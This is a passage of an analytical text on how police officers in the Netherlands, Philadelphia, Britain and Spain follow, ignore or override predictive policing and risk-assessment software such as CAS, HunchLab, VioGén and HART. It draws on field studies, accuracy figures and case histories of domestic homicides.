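At a briefing in June 2018, several officers objected to a suspect shown on a slide. CAS had predicted a high level of nuisance, and an intelligence officer had searched the police databases and added the man by hand. The officers knew him as a much more serious offender and said it was ridiculous to watch him for nuisance. Their commander answered that the information came from the intelligence department, so there would surely be a reasonable link, and the officers dropped the matter. The link was their colleague's guess, and they might well have kept disputing it if she had presented it as one.

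Officers' awe of the software probably made it harder for them to overrule it. One had heard how many variables it used and concluded that it "must really be a monster". Another thought a neighbourhood officer's view of local crime was subjective by comparison and might reflect that officer's own agenda.

Ignoring the advice also became harder. One officer told Waardenburg that the briefing used to just mention a higher chance of burglary, but now patrols had to report at the end of the shift that they had been to the area and had seen nothing. A manager can learn from such a report that the officer went, but not whether he thought the trip was worthwhile.

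CAS was officially in use across the Netherlands during these years, but intelligence officers at the station Waardenburg studied said they no longer referred to it. A list of stations using CAS would therefore have been a poor guide to where its predictions influenced patrols. Her fieldwork ended in April 2019, so it does not show whether the police still use the program.

### Patrolling the predicted squares in Philadelphia

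The Philadelphia police gave their officers predictions without an intelligence officer in between. In *Conflicts and congruencies between predictive policing and the patrol officer's craft* (2019), Ratcliffe, Taylor and Fisher describe how the officers reacted during an experiment from June 2015 to January 2016. For each eight-hour shift, a program called HunchLab picked three squares, each 500 feet (about 150 metres) wide, in every district. It predicted daytime property crime in the summer and evening violent crime in the winter.

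In each phase the researchers randomly divided 20 police districts into four groups of five. One group patrolled as usual. In the second, officers heard about the squares at roll call and concentrated on them when they could. The third and fourth groups did the same, and also assigned one car to the squares, marked in one group and unmarked in the other. The crews of these cars did not have to answer radio calls from elsewhere. Eight researchers rode with them and wrote 101 sets of field notes.

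Some predictions matched what officers already thought. One crew thought two of its three squares made sense because they were near main roads and shops, but saw no point in the third, which was in a quiet corner of the district. A few officers found that the predictions added to their experience. One had worked in her district for years and was surprised at how many of its streets she had never patrolled. Others had time to talk to residents and learned from them.

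The crew with the quiet corner also complained to the researcher in the back of the car that HunchLab had not moved one of their squares in the days after a recent homicide about a block outside it. The officers seem to have expected another shooting nearby. Ratcliffe and colleagues point to research showing that retaliatory shootings do happen in nearby blocks soon after the first, so the officers had a good reason to go elsewhere. But they could not reject or move a square.

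Other complaints were weaker. The same crew objected that the program had sent them to roughly the same place three nights in a row and no violent crime had happened there. That is likely even with a very good forecast, because the areas are so small. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the chance of a violent crime during a shift is 0.2% in an ordinary square and five times as high, 1%, in a predicted square. An officer who spends 60 shifts in the predicted square still has a 55% chance of never encountering one there (0.99 to the power of 60). In the ordinary square the chance is 89%, and few officers could tell the two squares apart from memory.

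Many officers rejected the whole idea of computer predictions. "No computer algorithm can interpret real life," one said. Yet they accepted the department's ordinary crime maps, which used the same data. Ratcliffe and colleagues suggest the maps were easier to accept because they showed only past crimes and let officers draw their own conclusions. Several officers wanted to choose the squares themselves, or at least adjust them. In effect, they wanted a formal power to override the program, which the experiment did not give them.

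Despite all this, the crews seem mostly to have gone where they were sent. Ratcliffe and colleagues describe officers "vigorously patrolling the grids" even as they complained. One crew cursed the project each time the radio announced a call they couldn't take. The crew that saw no point in the quiet corner still patrolled it after dark, and sent home some children playing in the street after curfew. There were also hints that some officers didn't comply. One with ten jobs waiting said sarcastically, "So I'm really gonna patrol that grid area."

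The notes probably understate how often officers ignored the squares, because it is harder to skip an assignment with a researcher in the car. The researchers also rode only in districts that had set aside a car for the squares. They did not ride in the five districts where officers visited the squares when they could, and where nobody would have noticed if they stayed away.

The experiment had some success with marked cars and property crime, and none with the other combinations. This gives the sceptics some support, but it does not show that they would have chosen better places. No district sent a dedicated car to squares picked by its own officers, a comparison that would have tested their claim to know where the crime was.

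### British officers who said they would switch it off

The British evidence is what people said in interviews, not what they did. For *The 'uberization of policing'?*, Sandhu and Fussey (2020) interviewed 40 members of four major UK police organisations in 2017 and 2019. They do not name the organisations, so some may be outside England. The interviewees included software developers, analysts and senior officers as well as frontline police, and only some of them would ever have to follow a prediction on patrol.

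A chief inspector helping to develop a forecasting app said it would notify officers by phone when they were near a hotspot. An officer would tap to accept the task and might then receive a request to patrol on foot for 20 minutes. He compared this to how Uber directs its drivers. He and a software developer expected officers to resist, and proposed to award them points for reaching a hotspot and more points for doing something useful there, such as visiting a shop that had often been robbed. The force could then publish the scores.

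Officers who had used such software were less enthusiastic. Many complained that they already knew what it predicted. The head of a digital policing unit cited a prediction that retail theft would be concentrated in shopping malls. A detective inspector who had tried a domestic violence tool found that it flagged the people she already expected, given their recent history. Some specialists also felt insulted that a machine might replace their expertise.

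Others distrusted the data. One officer said that his force disproportionately stopped young black men, so a program trained on stop and search records would recommend targeting them. Several described a feedback loop in which, as one put it, "hotspots get hotter". They said that a prediction sends officers to an area, the officers record more crime because they are there, and the new records produce further predictions for the same area.

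If a prediction only repeats what an officer already believes, he has no reason to override it. If it reflects biased policing, he may be right to reject it, but his own sense of where the trouble is comes from the same patrols and may be biased in the same direction. He will also find it hard to use a general doubt about the data as a reason not to send a car to a particular street on a particular evening. An officer who thinks the whole system is unsound may find it simpler to stop looking at it.

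The most sceptical officers told Sandhu and Fussey that they would deactivate the software until the problem of bias was solved. Others, who knew about the plan to award points, said that they would switch it on but rarely follow it. Only a few officers expressed such reluctance, and the interviewers did not observe patrols to see whether they acted on it. A scoring scheme might have changed their behaviour, though an officer could presumably earn the point for arriving just by driving through the area.

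One English force, Kent, tried PredPol and did not renew its licence. Sandhu and Fussey mention this as an early sign of police opposition, but do not say why Kent made the decision. According to Karanasios, the government announced a national forecasting prototype in August 2025, with £4 million of initial funding and nationwide deployment due by 2030. The system is to combine crime maps with an analysis of patterns of behaviour, using data from the police, local councils and social services. His research with English forces, unpublished as of March 2026, suggests that officers need to trust and mistrust such recommendations at the same time. That will be difficult with an app that only lets them accept a task or switch it off.

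### Does disagreement have to be declared?

The officers differed in how likely anyone was to notice if they didn't follow a prediction. Dutch intelligence officers could drop one without anyone noticing, but Dutch patrol officers had to report back. In Philadelphia, dedicated crews were assigned to the predicted areas, while officers in the second group of districts went there when they could. The British officers expected to be able to turn the software off, although the proposed scores would have made this visible. None of the three studies describes a patrol officer who had to record a reason for rejecting a prediction.

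If officers can easily ignore a prediction silently but find it hard to override one formally, the same doubt should lead them to ignore it when nobody is watching and follow it when somebody is. The Dutch intelligence officers fit this pattern well. They had no success when they took their objections to the data scientists, but managers were pleased with them when they quietly deleted the predictions they disliked, even though the people, software and doubts were the same in both cases. The dedicated crews in Philadelphia also fit, since they patrolled squares they considered pointless.

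At first, however, the intelligence officers passed on every prediction, even though they could have deleted some without anyone noticing. Their reason was much the same as the one PRECOBS operators gave for accepting doubtful alerts. They began deleting predictions only after managers had complained about the length of the list and they themselves had learned more about police work. The complaint meant that they could now also be blamed for a long list. Being able to delete predictions unnoticed was therefore not enough, and the officers also needed confidence in their own judgement and some encouragement to use it, much like the senior PRECOBS operators who dared to change the settings.

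Lack of time is a rival explanation, and a persuasive one in Philadelphia. "If we had what we needed (staff and cars) it wouldn't be so bad," one officer said of the project. An officer with ten jobs waiting may skip a square even if he believes the prediction. Officers also felt they were letting colleagues down by staying in the squares. They were allowed to back up a colleague who asked for help, but not everybody understood this early in the experiment. Workload doesn't explain why the Dutch intelligence officers made extra work for themselves by building an alternative to CAS.

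Some officers may have criticised the predictions because they resented the project. The Philadelphia police had already taken part in several large experiments, and some senior officers were tired of them. One supervisor, who had to find a car for the squares, said that the extra cars and overtime his superiors had promised never came. Ratcliffe and colleagues admit that they could not always tell whether officers who criticised the program's accuracy wanted it to improve or only wanted to dispute the claims made for it.

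These explanations imply different behaviour. Officers who ignore predictions because they disbelieve them should skip the squares that seem implausible and visit the rest. If they are short of time, they should skip plausible and implausible squares alike on busy shifts. If they already know what the predictions show, they should turn up in many of the predicted places whether or not they have looked at the app. The observers in Philadelphia recorded what officers were doing every 15 minutes, so researchers could compare these records with what the same officers said about each square. Ratcliffe and colleagues do not make that comparison in their article, which covers only the written notes.

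## Domestic violence risk scores in Spain

Spanish police officers who interview a woman about a violent partner must assess her with VioGén, a national computer system, before she leaves the station. The system gives her a risk level, and the police must then provide the protection that goes with that level. They can't disregard the result the way a patrol officer who doubts a crime forecast can often drive somewhere else.

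Spain's interior ministry introduced the VioGén risk assessment system in 2007, three years after a law on violence by men against their partners and former partners. Police use it everywhere except Catalonia and the Basque Country, which have their own forces. The current protocol, the Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025), took effect on 30 June 2025. According to the protocol, about 31,000 police users have made more than 7 million assessments of over 831,500 women. Officers can override the result, but they reportedly leave it unchanged 95% of the time, which critics cite as evidence that the algorithm makes the decision.

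### From questionnaire to police protection

An officer, never the woman, fills in a form called the VPR. In 2022 it had 35 questions, such as whether the violence had escalated in the past six months, whether the man abused drugs or alcohol, and whether the woman had told him she wanted to leave. Each can be answered yes, no or don't know. Officers are supposed to check her account against witnesses, relatives, documents and the man, and to leave as few "don't knows" as possible.

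VioGén then adds up the answers, as Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, explains in *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk*. Some answers have more weight than others:

*S* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₃₅*x*₃₅

Each *x* is 1 if a risk factor is present and 0 if not, each *w* is the weight of that factor, and the risk level depends on which cut-offs the total *S* passes. To revise an earlier form, researchers compared 65 possible indicators with the violence police recorded over the next six months in 6,613 new cases. The exact formula is secret. Juan José López Ossorio, a ministry psychologist who helped create the system, declined to disclose it to Catanzaro (2020) for the AlgorithmWatch report *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*.

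A single answer can change a woman's risk level. Suppose, using invented weights, that the use of a weapon counts for 3 points, recent escalation for 2 and the man's unemployment for 1, and that medium risk begins at 5. A woman whose unemployed husband attacked her with a knife scores 4, which is low risk. If she also mentions that the attacks have been getting worse, she scores 6, which is medium risk. If she is too frightened or tired to mention it, the screen doesn't show that anything is missing.

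Since 2019 the software has also calculated an H-scale score, which estimates the risk that the man will kill the woman. A high score automatically raises the risk level, and the system can flag the case to judges and prosecutors as having "special relevance".

Under the 2025 protocol, the police must provide at least the following. Each level also includes the measures for the levels below it.

| Risk level | Main protection | Next routine assessment |
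|---|---|---|
| Low | Emergency numbers, safety advice, contact by phone or in person | Within 60 days if a court order is in force, otherwise 90 |
| Medium | Occasional checks at her home and workplace, an escort to court if there may be a risk | Within 30 days |
| High | Frequent random checks on the man's movements, a request to prosecutors for an electronic tag | Within 7 days |
| Extreme | Permanent police protection in person, intensive monitoring of the man | Within 72 hours |

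Officers first reassess anyone at medium risk or above within 15 days of the original assessment. They use a different form for these follow-ups, the VPER, as long as there has been no new violence. If the victim makes a new complaint or the aggressor breaks a restraining order, officers use the VPR again.

### Officers can raise the score but not lower it

Under the protocol, the officer makes the final decision and may agree or disagree with VioGén based on the available information and "su conocimiento y experiencia" (knowledge and experience). Few police rules on software cite experience so plainly as grounds for a decision. But a later paragraph allows officers only to raise the risk level, and only because of indications that the form's questions do not cover.

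This is close to Meehl's broken-leg rule. An officer may add a fact the formula leaves out, but has no formal grounds for arguing that the formula gives too little weight to a fact it includes. If the form has a question about strangling, an officer who has seen several such cases end badly can't cite that experience as a new indication. The wording for follow-up assessments is looser and also lets officers cite "professional observations" that the form leaves out.

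Neither paragraph requires officers to justify raising the level in writing, though elsewhere the protocol lets them add any comments they like. But officers who withdraw protection and close a case because they can't find the woman, or because she has repeatedly refused protection, must record the specific reasons and what they did to help her.

The one-way rule is meant to stop an officer's hunch from leaving a woman with less protection than the formula would give her. But an officer who thinks a score is too high can't reassign patrols to another woman who needs them more.

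Officers could already raise scores before 2025, and the revision did not change this much. It did abolish the lowest of the five levels, "no apreciado", which English accounts translate as "negligible" or "unappreciated". According to Eticas, 45% of cases had received that level. The ministry explained that the name suggested an absence of risk, although some of these women later suffered serious attacks. Such cases are now classed as low risk. Officers can therefore no longer make the small correction from negligible to low, so acceptance rates will probably look higher after the change than before it.

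Official documents differ in how certain they make the score sound. The *Guía de procedimiento de la valoración policial del riesgo 2020* (Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios, 2020), the police manual for the form, calls the assessment probabilistic and describes it as an aid to the professional who decides. Spain's official gazette, the Boletín Oficial del Estado (2025), refers to the assessment of a woman's "riesgo objetivo" (objective risk). An officer who thinks of the score as objective will presumably be more reluctant to disagree with it.

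### Where the 95% figure comes from

Catanzaro attributes the figure to a 2014 study. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), which Eticas produced without access to the code or the data, identifies the study as Zurita Bayona (2014). The Markup's *Police Are Looking to Algorithms to Predict Domestic Violence* repeats the figure from Eticas. None of the three sources gives the number of cases behind the figure, the period, or the kind of police unit, so readers can't judge whether it was ever representative of the whole country.

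The audit also uses the 95% figure for two different claims. It first reports that the score stays the same 95% of the time, and a page later that 95% of police officers choose not to alter it. If every officer in Spain raised one score in twenty, 95% of scores would stay the same, but no officer would always accept the score.

The newest version of this figure comes from 2024, when officials told reporters that police accept the scores about 95% of the time. The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* reports it, again without a sample. The officials may have made a new count or repeated the old one. If the count was new, the result is slightly surprising, because the 2019 form automatically moved many cases to a higher risk level and almost doubled the number at high risk, which should have left officers fewer scores to raise.

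The ministry could presumably answer this question from its own records. If officers had raised 5% of all scores since 2007, they would have made about 356,000 overrides, more than enough to study who makes them and why.

### What an acceptance rate of 95% can hide

Even if the 95% agreement figure were reliable, it would not show that officers defer to VioGén. Some of the agreement comes from the one-way rule, since an officer who considers a score too high can only accept it. Some would also occur by chance, since about 83% of active cases were at low or negligible risk in 2024 and two assessors working independently would agree most of the time.

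We can estimate roughly how much this explains. Suppose there were only two levels and VioGén put 83% of women in the lower one. An officer who ignored the woman in front of him and picked a level at random, choosing the lower one 83% of the time, would think the score was too low in 83% × 17% of cases, or about 14%. If he raised every one of those scores, his acceptance rate would still be 86%. A real officer relies on the same woman's account and the same file as the formula, so he should agree with it much more often than that.

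Officers who use their own judgement and mostly agree with the score could produce the 95% figure. So could officers who doubt the score but submit it anyway, or who change their answers until they get the score they want. Under the 2025 protocol, they can fill in the VPR as often as necessary for up to 72 hours, until they send the file to the court, and only the last version goes into that file. The ministry has a good reason for allowing this, since officers learn more in those hours and can replace the "don't knows". But an officer who finds the first result too low could also go back and reconsider a question he had answered "no". Changing answers may even be the only way to lower a score.

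The next table uses invented numbers for three police stations, each with 1,000 assessments. To keep the example simple, nobody in it thinks a score is too high.

| | Station A | Station B | Station C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer agrees with the first score | 950 | 800 | 800 |
| Officer thinks it is too low | 50 | 200 | 200 |
| … and raises it openly | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| … and changes the answers instead | 0 | 0 | 150 |
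| … and submits it anyway | 0 | 150 | 0 |
| Recorded acceptance rate | 95% | 95% | 95% |

At station B, officers suppress three-quarters of their doubts, and 150 women get less protection than the officer who met them thought they needed. At station C, those women get the protection, but the court receives answers that officers chose for their effect on the score. Anyone who later uses the forms to improve the formula will also be using false data. How often Spanish officers do this, if at all, is unknown.

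To tell whether officers agree with a risk score or just defer to it, the police would need to know what officers thought before they saw it. Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher who studies how AI influences human decisions, suggested to The New York Times that people should state their own decision first. If an officer writes "medium", sees a score of "low" and leaves it unchanged, he has probably deferred to it. But he may have changed his mind for good reasons, so somebody would still have to ask him. An officer who knows that his estimate will stay on file may also write "high" every time to protect himself.

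Earlier versions of the form, if the system keeps them, would show what happened at Station C. It would be suspicious if answers changed after the officer had seen the score, mostly in one direction and without a new witness or document. An unusual number of totals just above a cut-off would also be suspicious, such as many women with 5 points and strangely few with 4 in the invented example.

Another way to test whether officers agree with the scores is to compare busy weeks with quiet ones. If they do agree, they should raise about as many scores in both, provided that the cases are similar. Eticas cites a suggestion by Estévez Mendoza (2020) that officers become less willing to question the system as their workload increases. If that is right, officers accept some scores because they lack the time to question them.

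### The case of Lobna Hemid

On 11 January 2022, in an apartment outside Madrid, Bouthaer el Banaisati smashed a wooden shoe rack during an argument about chores and beat his wife, Lobna Hemid, with one of the pieces. Their four children, aged six to twelve, were at home. Hemid told the police that he regularly punched and kicked her and called her worthless. She had never reported him before.

An officer went through the 35 questions with her that night, and VioGén rated her risk as low. The police accepted the rating, and she went home without further protection. Her husband spent the night in custody and was released the next day. Seven weeks later he stabbed her to death and killed himself. She was 32 and was due in court the next day to file for divorce.

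The police have not released the completed form, so outsiders can't check which of these facts the officer entered, or whether a piece of broken furniture counted as a weapon. The New York Times found several things the police seem to have missed. Neighbours had heard Hemid's screams, and staff at the children's school said they had seen signs of trouble, but the police interviewed neither. Relatives said el Banaisati had a life-threatening cancer that made him behave erratically. Hemid was tired, and according to a police report she wanted to finish the interview and go home.

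There is no evidence that the officer had any doubts about the score before her death, and he may have agreed with it. The Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 5/2021, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2021) dates the protocol then in force to March 2019. Officers could already raise scores under that protocol, but an officer who hasn't spoken to the neighbours has little basis for challenging a low one, whether from experience or from the file. The most obvious failure was that the police didn't gather enough information, which would have made a person's assessment as unreliable as a formula's.

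The score mattered more in the weeks that followed. A few days after the attack, Hemid obtained a restraining order. Her family and friends say her husband largely ignored it. He moved to within 500 metres of her and kept threatening her. Her brother-in-law asked her public lawyer for help, and he says the lawyer answered that the police "won't do anything, it has a low risk score". It is unclear whether anybody told the police about the breaches. Under the present protocol, a breach requires a new VPR, but a family that expects the police to do nothing may not report it.

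Judges have relied on low scores too. In Castellón in 2018, a woman gave the police recordings in which her husband threatened that they would all end up dead. A judge refused to stop him from seeing their two daughters, partly because VioGén had rated the risk as low. Seven months after she went to the police, he killed both girls. Judges receive the list of answers and the resulting risk level. If an officer thought the level was wrong but left it unchanged and added no comment, the judge cannot know that, much like the patrols who received a PRECOBS memo.

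### How many women died after a low score

Between 2007 and 2024, men in Spain killed 990 current or former partners, and VioGén had assessed 247 of these women. The ministry declined to give their risk levels, so The New York Times went through reports by a judicial agency from 2010 to 2022, which give the levels of 98 women who were later killed. The level was negligible or low for 55 of them (56%).

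A risk score can be better than chance even if most of the women killed had been rated low or negligible risk, because most women who report violence get those ratings. If the two levels contain 83% of the women and 56% of the deaths, the remaining 17% of the women account for 44% of the deaths. Women in this higher-risk group were therefore nearly four times as likely to be killed as those in the lower group. The comparison is rough, because the 83% describes active cases in 2024 and the deaths are older. It also understates how well the score separates the two groups if police protection saved some women in the higher-risk group.

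The ministry objects to judging VioGén by homicides at all. Some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment, and some were by a different partner from the one the woman had reported. Killings are also very rare, at about 0.03% of the women who reported violence, according to the ministry.

A poster by Martinez, Garcia and colleagues shows how hard it is to predict killings this rare. About 16 women a year are killed after reporting their partner. The H-scale catches roughly 80% of such cases, so at best it would flag 13 of the 16. But nearly 11,000 cases carried the flag in an average month of 2024, more than 800 flagged women for each one who will be killed. The researchers ask whether judges should lock up all 11,000 men.

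An experienced officer has the same problem, with fewer cases to learn from. Even if a different officer had assessed each of the 247 women, over 99% of VioGén's police users would never have handled a case that ended in a killing, so they can't have learned from their own work which cases do. Repeat assaults are more common, occurring in about 15% of cases, so an officer could in principle compare his impressions with what followed. English research has tested how well officers predict repeat abuse unaided.

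VioGén predicts repeat assaults moderately well. In a 2017 study, López Ossorio's team found values between 0.658 and 0.8 for the *area under the curve*, which is the chance that the formula gives a higher score to a woman who will be attacked again than to one who won't. Tossing a coin would get 0.5. At 0.7, the formula ranks three in ten such pairs the wrong way round. An officer who doubts a particular score will therefore sometimes be right, but he can't tell from the error rate which scores are wrong. A "low" rating doesn't help him either, because 14% of the women at that level reported further harm, compared with 8% at the negligible level.

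### Caseloads and scarce protection

Spanish officers have a motive to raise scores. If a man kills his wife after an officer marked her as low risk, the case may be widely reported, whereas hardly anyone will notice some unnecessary patrols. If officers weighed these unequal risks of blame, as in the calculation for burglary alerts, we would expect them to override scores often, rather than in one in twenty cases. The need to justify an override doesn't seem to explain why overrides are so rare. Spanish officers don't have to give a written reason, yet they apparently override VioGén far less often than PRECOBS operators rejected alerts. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but it suggests that something else discourages Spanish officers from changing the scores.

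Lack of time may be one reason officers find it hard to overrule a score. A commander in Seville told The New York Times that about 20 new cases arrive every day. In some places a single officer is responsible for more than 100 victims, and a police union described its members in many provinces as overwhelmed. An officer can accept a score immediately, but may have to visit the neighbours to find information that the form doesn't cover.

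Raising a score also makes work for an officer's colleagues. The measures for each level are compulsory, so an officer who moves a woman to extreme risk commits the force to guarding her day and night. If his unit lacks the staff, he must tell his superiors, and the shortage is recorded in VioGén. The burden of raising a score is certain and immediate, while the disaster it might prevent is very unlikely in any one case. An officer can therefore leave a score he doubts unchanged even if he has no particular faith in the algorithm.

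Eticas goes further and claims that the system assigns only as many extreme scores as the state can afford. The ministry may well have considered budgets when it chose the cut-offs. But according to the protocol, the cut-offs stay fixed while the system operates, which rules out automatic rationing, and Eticas never saw the code. Where staff are scarce, officers could produce much the same result because they know what their station can manage.

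### A court found against the state after a negligible score

Stefany González Escarraman went to the police near Seville in 2016, after her husband punched her in the face and choked her. They interviewed her for about five hours, and VioGén rated the risk as negligible. The next day a judge refused her a restraining order, citing the score and her husband's lack of a criminal record. About a month later her husband stabbed her to death in front of their children.

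In 2020 her family won a case against the state for failing to measure the risk adequately and to protect her, so in this case a negligible score did not excuse the authorities. That should encourage the ministry to want officers who question low scores. It may do less to encourage the officers, because it was the state that lost, and The New York Times does not report any penalty for the people who interviewed her. It is unclear whether an officer would be in more trouble for overriding a score without justification than for accepting a low score when the woman is later killed. The rules do allow an officer to raise a score if he can point to something that the form leaves out.

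Critics of VioGén disagree about who gets the blame. Susana Pavlou, who co-wrote a European Union report on the system, thinks the algorithm "kind of absolves the police" of responsibility for assessing the victim. Agudo thinks people credit the system when it succeeds and blame the human supervisor when it fails. Both can be true, since an officer may feel covered when he accepts the score but be blamed for the decision after a death.

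### Who should judge the risk

Some victims' organisations would abolish the low-risk level. Carme Vidal Estruel of Tamaia, an association in Barcelona, told Catanzaro that a woman is in maximum danger when she reports a man, because he realises he is losing his hold on her. This may be true of the days after a report, but a force that treated every woman as high-risk would have the same number of patrols and would have to choose between the women in some other way.

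More than 80% of the women who spoke to Eticas described problems with the questionnaire, often because they had been in shock when they answered it. Eticas worked with a survivors' foundation and doesn't claim its sample was random, but other accounts agree. A woman called Luz repeatedly got a low score because she was ashamed to tell everything to officers she knew personally. Her level rose to extreme after a specialist lawyer helped her. The 2004 law had provided for teams of psychologists, social workers and forensic doctors to deal with these cases, but the government cut them back after the 2008 financial crisis. Such staff could learn things that the form misses, and the protocol allows an override on those grounds.

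Eticas also proposes that officers accompany each score with a written professional opinion. Accepting a score would then no longer be the easy option, whereas requiring an opinion only for changes would give officers another reason to leave the score alone. However, an officer responsible for 100 victims might soon start pasting the same sentence into every case.

VioGén's designers respond that Spain previously relied on officers' judgement. Antonio Pueyo, a psychologist who advises the programme, recalls that investigations used to depend on the experience of whichever policeman was on duty, and that a woman attacked late at night might meet a young officer with very little experience. The ministry credits VioGén with a fall in repeat attacks from 40% of cases to 15% since 2007, but police protection, court orders and the form all changed over the same years. Juanjo Medina, a criminologist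 at the University of Seville, once called the system one of the best available, but he told The Markup that "we don't really know" whether giving police such tools improves their response. Much of the favourable research comes from people who work on VioGén for the government, and the ministry has refused to let outsiders audit the algorithm.

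## Offender and victim risk judgements in English forces

The Spanish rule that officers may raise a risk score but not lower it rests partly on distrust of their judgement. Research in Durham Constabulary and Greater Manchester Police compared officers' predictions with what happened later, which gives some idea of whether that distrust is fair.

### How HART forecast reoffending in Durham

After an arrest in England, a custody officer decides whether to prosecute, bail or detain the suspect, or offer an alternative to court. In Durham, one alternative was Checkpoint, a rehabilitation programme for people at moderate risk of reoffending. The force and criminologists at the University of Cambridge developed the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) to identify these people. Its forecasts were advisory, and in *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models*, Oswald, Grace and colleagues (2018) expected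 that officers would often override them based on their own knowledge.

HART sorted suspects into three groups by how they were likely to offend over the next two years. High-risk suspects were likely to commit a new serious offence, such as murder, robbery, grievous bodily harm or any sexual or firearms offence. Moderate-risk suspects were likely to commit only less serious offences, and low-risk suspects were likely to commit none. The researchers built the model from about 104,000 custody events between 2008 and 2012. It used 34 facts about each suspect, mostly criminal history, along with age, sex, postcode and the number of intelligence reports the police held on the suspect, whatever their quality.

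The method, called a *random forest*, combines many decision trees, each a series of questions about the suspect that ends in a forecast. HART had 509 trees, each built from a random selection of past cases and facts. Each tree's forecast counted as one vote, and the risk group with the most votes became HART's forecast. *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers* (Urwin, 2016) gives the votes for several suspects. One man got 454 votes for low risk. Another got 198 for low, 196 for moderate and 115 for high, so HART also rated him low risk. An officer who saw only the word "low" would not know that the second forecast was almost a tie.

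The force also decided that rating a future serious offender as low risk was a worse mistake than rating a harmless person as high risk. The finished model rated about two harmless people as high risk for each future serious offender it rated as low risk.

Urwin, who worked for Durham Constabulary, tested HART on 14,882 custody events from 2013 that the researchers had not used to build it. It was right 62.8% of the time, down from an estimated 68.5% on the data used to build it. About 2% of the people it rated low risk had a new arrest for a serious offence within two years, which Urwin presents as 98% certainty that the worst error will not occur. But only about 12% of all suspects had such an arrest, so anyone who predicted no such arrest for every suspect would have been right 88% of the time.

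Her counts also imply that only about a third of the high-risk forecasts were correct. An officer who rejected them all would have been right about twice as often as wrong, but would also have rejected 931 correct forecasts.

In all these figures, an arrest counts as proof of reoffending. Urwin examined three suspects HART had rated low risk whom the police later arrested for serious offences. In two cases the police took no further action, and in the third a court found the man not guilty. Some of the low-risk ratings counted as errors may therefore have been correct.

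### What custody officers predicted

Durham asked its custody officers to make their own forecasts about each suspect without seeing HART's. They predicted whether the police would arrest the suspect for a new offence in the Durham area within two years, and whether any such offence would be serious. Urwin compared these predictions with HART's for 888 adults in the autumn of 2016.

Officers and HART put suspects in the same risk group 56% of the time. This is only a little better than the roughly 45% expected by chance, which is high because both put most suspects in the "moderate" group (64% for officers and 57% for HART).

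HART and the officers disagreed most about which suspects were high risk. HART rated 134 suspects high risk, and officers gave only 14 of them the same rating. Urwin suggests that officers chose "moderate" when unsure to avoid a serious mistake in either direction.

A more flattering explanation is that officers chose "high" less often than HART because they were trying to be right. If an officer thinks a suspect has a 30% chance of committing a serious offence, the prediction most likely to be right is that he won't. Hardly anyone has a better than even chance of committing a serious offence within two years, so an officer aiming for accuracy should seldom choose "high". HART gave that rating more often because the force had told its designers that missing a serious offender was worse than wrongly rating someone "high". An officer's estimate of how dangerous a suspect was could therefore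 match HART's even when they put him in different groups.

### What the accuracy figures mean

The main comparison covers people who entered custody in Durham and Darlington between September 2016 and October 2017, with a two-year follow-up. Geoffrey Barnes, the Cambridge criminologist who had helped to build HART, oversaw it. *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending* (Thompson, 2022), an article in the trade magazine Police Professional, describes the preliminary report of his results. Barnes intended to publish a full study later.

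Overall, HART put 53.8% of people in the right group and the custody officers put 52.2% there. Neither result is impressive, since answering "moderate" every time would have been right for about 48.5% of the suspects in HART's original data. Thompson doesn't report the number of cases. The 1.6-point gap could easily be luck in a sample of 1,000 people, but probably not in one of 10,000.

HART's low-risk ratings were much more accurate than officers'. Of the people HART rated low risk, 78.8% did not return to custody, compared with 66.5% of those whom officers rated low risk. An officer who overrules HART to call someone low risk therefore has little justification unless he has specific information about that person.

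A third pair of figures is harder to interpret. According to Thompson, HART had given a high-risk rating to 89.8% of the people who returned for a serious offence, and officers had given one to 81.2%. But in the autumn of 2016 officers rated only 6% of suspects high risk. If about 12% of suspects go on to commit a serious offence, as in 2013, officers could have rated at most about half of them high risk. Officers may have changed how they used the rating, but more likely the figures include serious reoffenders rated either moderate or high. On that measure HART scored about 94% in 2013.

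The overall figures are more encouraging than they look for someone deciding whether to override HART. When the officer and HART agree, they are right or wrong together, so they differ in accuracy only where they disagree. If they disagreed about 44 people in every 100, as in Urwin's sample, HART was right about only 1.6 more of those people than the officers were. Always following HART would have put barely more people in the right group than always following the officer. The choice still matters, because HART and officers make different mistakes, and mistakes about dangerous people are worse.

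The comparison also found that HART was 62.8% accurate on arrests from 2013 and 53.8% accurate on arrests from 2016 and 2017. The groups of people differed, so the gap isn't a clean measure of decline, but a model trained on arrests up to 2012 will presumably fit later ones less well. *UK police are using AI to inform custodial decisions* reports that Durham had meanwhile changed the model because of concern that it could discriminate against people from poorer areas. The force stopped using HART in September 2020, citing the resources needed to keep refreshing the model and to meet ethical and legal requirements. *Risk assessment tools in policing contexts* (Kent, Fazel and colleagues, 2026) gives the same reason but puts the date at 2021.

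Supporters of HART, including the criminologist Lawrence Sherman, argued that it drew on more experience than any officer has. Sherman pointed out in the University of Cambridge's *Helping police make custody decisions using artificial intelligence* that nobody can remember 100,000 custody decisions. Feedback may matter more than the number of cases. HART's designers knew what each suspect did over the next two years, whereas a custody officer may never hear of a suspect again unless he returns to custody. Urwin cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust only if the work has regular patterns and the expert has had a chance to learn them.

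HART used only Durham's own records, so it had no information about offences in a neighbouring force's area, which officers could look up on national databases. In five of the nine cases that Urwin studied in detail, the Police National Computer held warnings about the suspect, for example that he was violent or suicidal. An officer can cite such a warning as a reason to override HART.

### Domestic abuse grades in Greater Manchester

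Police in England and Wales use a questionnaire called DASH when they attend a domestic abuse incident. An officer asks the victim 28 questions, then grades the case as standard, medium or high risk based on the answers and the officer's own judgement. No formula produces the grade, so officers have nothing to override, and the grades show how well they judge risk without an algorithmic score. Victims in high-risk cases get protective services, while the rest typically receive little or no specialist help.

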